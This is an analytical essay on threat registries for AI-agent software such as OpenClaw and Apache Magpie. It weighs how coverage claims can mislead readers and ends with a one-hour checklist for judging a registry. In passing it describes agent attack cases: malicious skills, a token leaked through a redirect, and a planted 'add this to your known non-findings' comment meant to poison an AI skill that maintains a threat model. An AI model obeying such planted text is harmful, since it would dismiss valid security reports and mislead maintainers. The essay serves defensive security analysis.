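OpenClaw's registry covers 91 percent of the project's advisories under loose matching and 49 percent under strict matching. Few people choosing an agent framework will do that matching. They are more likely to skim the registry, see a long table with a defense beside most threats, and form an impression of how safe the software is.

### The false-assurance argument

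The argument that this impression misleads people has three steps:

1. Readers take a full table for a safe system.
2. The table shows what its authors thought of, which may be much more than anyone tested.
3. Readers therefore become more confident although the software is no safer.

The best evidence that people confuse coverage with safety comes from a study of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied products that watch a company's computers for signs of attack, and found at least 19 security vendors using ATT&CK in their advertising. A cyber risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage, and took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

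That is one company's account of people buying commercial products. Readers of a volunteer registry may be warier, especially if it describes risks bluntly. In February, OpenClaw rated the residual risk of 12 of its 22 threats High or Critical, with comments such as "Tokens stored in plaintext", so readers would be unlikely to mistake those ratings for a safety certificate.

The second step is true of most registries. OpenClaw links none of its entries to a test. A table can also look complete because its authors reviewed each component separately and never examined the connections. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 TROOPERS conference talk, treats every hand-off between an agent's parts, such as from planning to tool use, as a trust boundary. The speaker considers a diagram that shows none of these boundaries to be only an optimistic component diagram.

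The conclusion has the least evidence behind it. A registry can reduce risk if maintainers act on it. OpenClaw's first registry recommended VirusTotal scanning, which the project has since built, but the work had already begun and news of malicious skills was reason enough to finish it. A registry can also increase risk. A parent who reads that the Docker sandbox is on by default may leave it off and then install skills more freely. Researchers could measure the effect by showing the registry to half of a group of new users and comparing the two halves' settings. None of the OpenClaw studies did this.

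### What ATT&CK coverage measures

Virkud and colleagues collected the detection rules of three commercial products in October 2022. A rule is a search that raises an alert when, for example, a program deletes a computer's logs. Vendors label most rules with ATT&CK techniques, and a product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules has that label. The researchers also analyzed Sigma, a set of rules that anyone can contribute to.

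| Rule set | Labeled rules | Share of 191 techniques covered | Share covered by high-risk and critical rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma (crowdsourced) | 2,195 | 79% | Not comparable |

Coverage at Splunk and Elastic fell by about half when the researchers removed rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to act on alerts from those rules. A technique also counts as covered no matter how many rules it has. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while about a tenth of techniques had a single rule in a given product.

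Sigma's contributors covered far more techniques than any vendor did. But Virkud and colleagues caution that crowdsourced rules may not go through uniform quality checks, and Sigma's coverage drops when its less critical rules are left out. Volunteers may be better at making a list broad than at making every item useful.

Vendors often had good reasons for leaving techniques out. The same 53 of the 191 techniques were missing from all three products. For 21 of these, the researchers judged that the available detection methods don't work well, and in 14 cases MITRE itself warns of this. Aiming for 100 percent coverage might therefore make a product worse.

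The labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that at least two products target. The products agreed on only 37 of the 296 technique labels they gave to these threats, or 12.5 percent. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a command that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labeled this use as a sign that the attacker is controlling the computer, while Splunk labeled it as a sign that the attacker is stealing data.

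Much of this applies to agent registries. A project can claim to cover a heading with one entry, however thin, and two competent analysts may choose different ATLAS IDs for the same threat. The possibility of such disagreement weakens the criticism of OpenClaw's ATLAS mapping, except for the ID that doesn't exist.

Coverage in a registry is weaker evidence than coverage in a detection product, because a detection rule is working code that should raise an alert for at least one form of the attack, while a registry entry may be one sentence with no defense behind it. Gaps in a registry are also harder to excuse, since anyone can write down a threat that would be impractical to detect. The study compared rules and didn't attack the products, so it can't show whether products with higher coverage stop more attacks.

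### Claims of full OWASP coverage

The OWASP agentic Top 10 has only ten headings, so a vendor can claim full coverage much more easily than with ATT&CK. Palo Alto Networks claimed "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks" on 10 December 2025, the day after OWASP published the list. The company's post gives details for four of the ten, briefly mentions a fifth, and includes no test results. For identity abuse, the product identifies excessive permissions, recommends tighter ones and records what agents do, which are reasonable features but don't block an attack.

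SecuraAI's *Project Feral* (2026) advertises perfect OWASP and MAESTRO scores for its analysis of OpenClaw, but these scores likewise measure only the breadth of the analysis. A buyer could easily mistake them for test results, although at that point the analysts had studied only the software's architecture and were still recruiting people to carry out hands-on attacks.

A tool can have a complete mapping and still provide no protection. Microsoft's open-source toolkit checks an agent's actions against policies, and the *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* refers readers to a mapping of every category in the OWASP list. The same document warns that the toolkit allows every action if the user loads no policies. A developer who imports the toolkit without configuring it gets what Microsoft calls a false "governed" status. The security company Periculo identified these problems in an outside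 test, and Microsoft now provides two commands that show whether enforcement is working.

An outside review is better evidence, but its scope matters. The maintainers of Super Tanks, an open-source project that also controls what agents may do, asked the security company 7ASecurity to review its architecture, threat model and OWASP mapping. *Lightweight Threat Model* (Aranguren and Aranguren, 2026) reports a credible design with several layers of defense. It also describes seven threats, three of them rated High, and the risk that remains. For example, Super Tanks scans code that an agent proposes, but once someone approves it, the code runs with the installation's full privileges unless a separate sandbox contains it.

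Aranguren and Aranguren state that they spent 1.35 person-days on the work and did not try any attacks on running software. Calling Super Tanks "independently reviewed" would be true, but it would leave out the facts a user most needs to interpret that label.

### Copied threat models

A threat model may also describe the wrong software. Docs.rs' *albert-cli 1.2.1* describes Albert as a command-line tool for AI development. Albert's reference documents come in a separate package for the Rust programming language, which Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.5.0* describes as covering "production patterns, security, and best practices". One of these documents is OpenClaw's threat model from February.

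Nobody adapted the threat model for Albert. Its title is still "OpenClaw Threat Model v1.0", and none of its 22 threats mentions Albert. The components it covers are OpenClaw's gateway, chat channels and marketplace, and its list of important files refers to OpenClaw's code, which is in a different programming language from Albert's. The document ends with instructions to report security problems to OpenClaw.

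Docs.rs' *Crate moe_reference* lists the document simply as THREAT_MODEL, beside others such as SECURITY and TESTING. Albert's developers may have included it as an example to learn from, which would be harmless, but a person or an AI agent that looks it up by that name could easily mistake it for Albert's own threat model. An AI tool searching for flaws in Albert would then start from the wrong trust boundaries.

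The copy is out of date even for OpenClaw, because it predates the marketplace's code scanning. It has the same version label as OpenClaw's current text, so readers can't tell them apart by the label, and only the outdated copy has a date.

A repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, contains OpenClaw's security README with the original title, links and contact person. A package on npm includes the same text. If the rest of such a package closely copies OpenClaw, most of the threat model will still fit. But a user who follows the contact details to report a flaw the copier introduced would reach people who can't fix it.

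These three cases show that a checklist shouldn't give a project credit just for having a file called "threat model", though they don't show how common copying is.

### The case for imperfect registries

Most volunteer projects would likely otherwise have no threat model, and maintainers would probably be the first affected. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes AI-assisted reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities under the software's threat model, yet take hours or days to evaluate. One example is a report that a program can take privileged actions when it already requires administrator access. If the project has documented that requirement, a maintainer can answer the report in minutes.

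OpenSSF and CNCF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly includes threat models in its advice on handling such reports at scale. The advice is based on experience and comes without measurements of the time saved. Trail of Bits' experience with AI-written reports also supports it, but Trail of Bits gives no figures either.

In Apache Magpie, for example, a maintainer takes a report through a fixed series of questions. The first three are whether it concerns an unsupported component or configuration, whether the attacker needs control of something the project trusts, and whether an exclusion applies. If no exclusion applies, the maintainer asks whether the problem breaks one of the project's promises. In Magpie's worked example, a tool follows a redirect to another website and sends it the user's access token. The report is valid and critical because no exclusion applies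 and the tool breaks a promise about credentials.

Faster decisions are useful only if the document is right, because an overly broad exclusion closes valid reports just as quickly. An attacker could also try to get such an exclusion added. Magpie's maintainers use an AI skill to help update their threat model, and one threat they record is a person planting a comment such as "add this to your known non-findings" so that the project dismisses similar reports in future. To guard against this, they check every proposed change against reports of problems they have already fixed, and reject it if it would have closed any of them.

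The benefit of a shared vocabulary is less certain because the ATT&CK labels rarely agreed. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels may not be a problem and could even be good. The risk assessment company valued ATT&CK for explaining incidents after they happen, not for predicting them. ATLAS IDs are probably useful in the same way, for looking up related attacks rather than comparing projects.

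Users benefit most when a project admits its weaknesses. Someone who reads that OpenClaw's skills run with the agent's privileges has a reason to avoid skills from strangers. Microsoft likewise warns that people may approve unsafe actions under time pressure. An incomplete registry with admissions like these is better than none, but a copied one may do more harm than good because it can lead both users and researchers to look in the wrong place.

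### A one-hour test

Someone deciding whether to rely on a registry can check it in about an hour:

1. Search the document for the project's own name, source files and security contact, to make sure that it describes this software. (5 minutes)
2. Find out when someone last reviewed the threats, and which version they reviewed. (10 minutes)
3. Count the threats that have no rating, and see what they have in common. (10 minutes)
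4. Pick the three most important defenses and look up their default settings in the installation guide. (15 minutes)
5. Trace the five latest advisories to entries. An entry counts only if it would have led a programmer to the faulty part of the software. (20 minutes)

Apache Magpie's threat model is a good one to try this on because it is unusually detailed and clearly describes Magpie down to individual tools.

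The maintainers last revised the document on 5 November 2026, and a change log shows three earlier versions since May. They reviewed development version 0.9.0, but the last release is 0.1.0, so anyone who installs the signed release gets older code than the document describes. The marketplace installs the latest code by default, which may be newer than the version they reviewed. The maintainers also commit to a quarterly exercise in which people attack the system, but their list of accepted gaps, carried over from May, still describes the exercise as unscheduled.

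All 36 of Magpie's promises have a severity rating, and nine are rated critical. But 16 of the 17 exclusions, including the warning that the model may not follow its instructions, have no rating. The 33 threats in the older STRIDE tables have none either. A reader can therefore see how serious a broken promise would be, but not how dangerous the unprotected areas are.

Most of Magpie's promises depend on a secure setup, with a sandbox and restricted permissions. Magpie requires this setup for its security skills but only recommends it for the rest. Without it, the agent can read and change anything the user's account can. Confirmation prompts are another important defense, but nothing detects whether the user has turned them off. The tool that checks commands also lets a command through if the check itself fails. Magpie's maintainers disclose all of this, so a careful reader can choose safer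 settings before starting.

Magpie has no published advisories, so for the last check the table substitutes the five highest-numbered issues from the past cases that the maintainers ran through their model.

| Problem | Matching promise | When the maintainers added the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Every project using Magpie got network access to the Apache Software Foundation's servers. | A project's default list of permitted servers contains only its own organization's. | November |
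| The agent could choose where a tool looked for credentials. | The agent can't direct a tool to credentials outside the documented folders. | By October |
| A vulnerability record could go public while still a draft. | A record becomes public only after review and a public advisory. | By October |
| A policy file left out a program that a skill relied on. | The policy lists every such program. | November |
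| Credentials were within reach of the agent or its sandbox. | With the secure setup, the agent can't read credentials. | By October |

All five problems now have a specific match, but only three did in October. Even three is generous, because the problems were already in the project's records when the maintainers wrote the October draft.

A maintainer could reasonably use this document to decide how to set up Magpie. It is weaker evidence of how Magpie would withstand an attack, since the lack of advisories may mean that the software has few flaws or that few outsiders have looked for them. By comparison, Microsoft's threat model has no date and no rating for any threat, although it describes dangerous defaults just as openly.

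A failed check doesn't have to rule out a project. If the document describes other software, it is safest to assume the project has no threat model. If the review is old or undated, recent advisories and release notes are a better guide to the current code. An unsafe default is the most urgent problem but often the easiest to fix, because the user can change the setting before giving the agent access to anything important.
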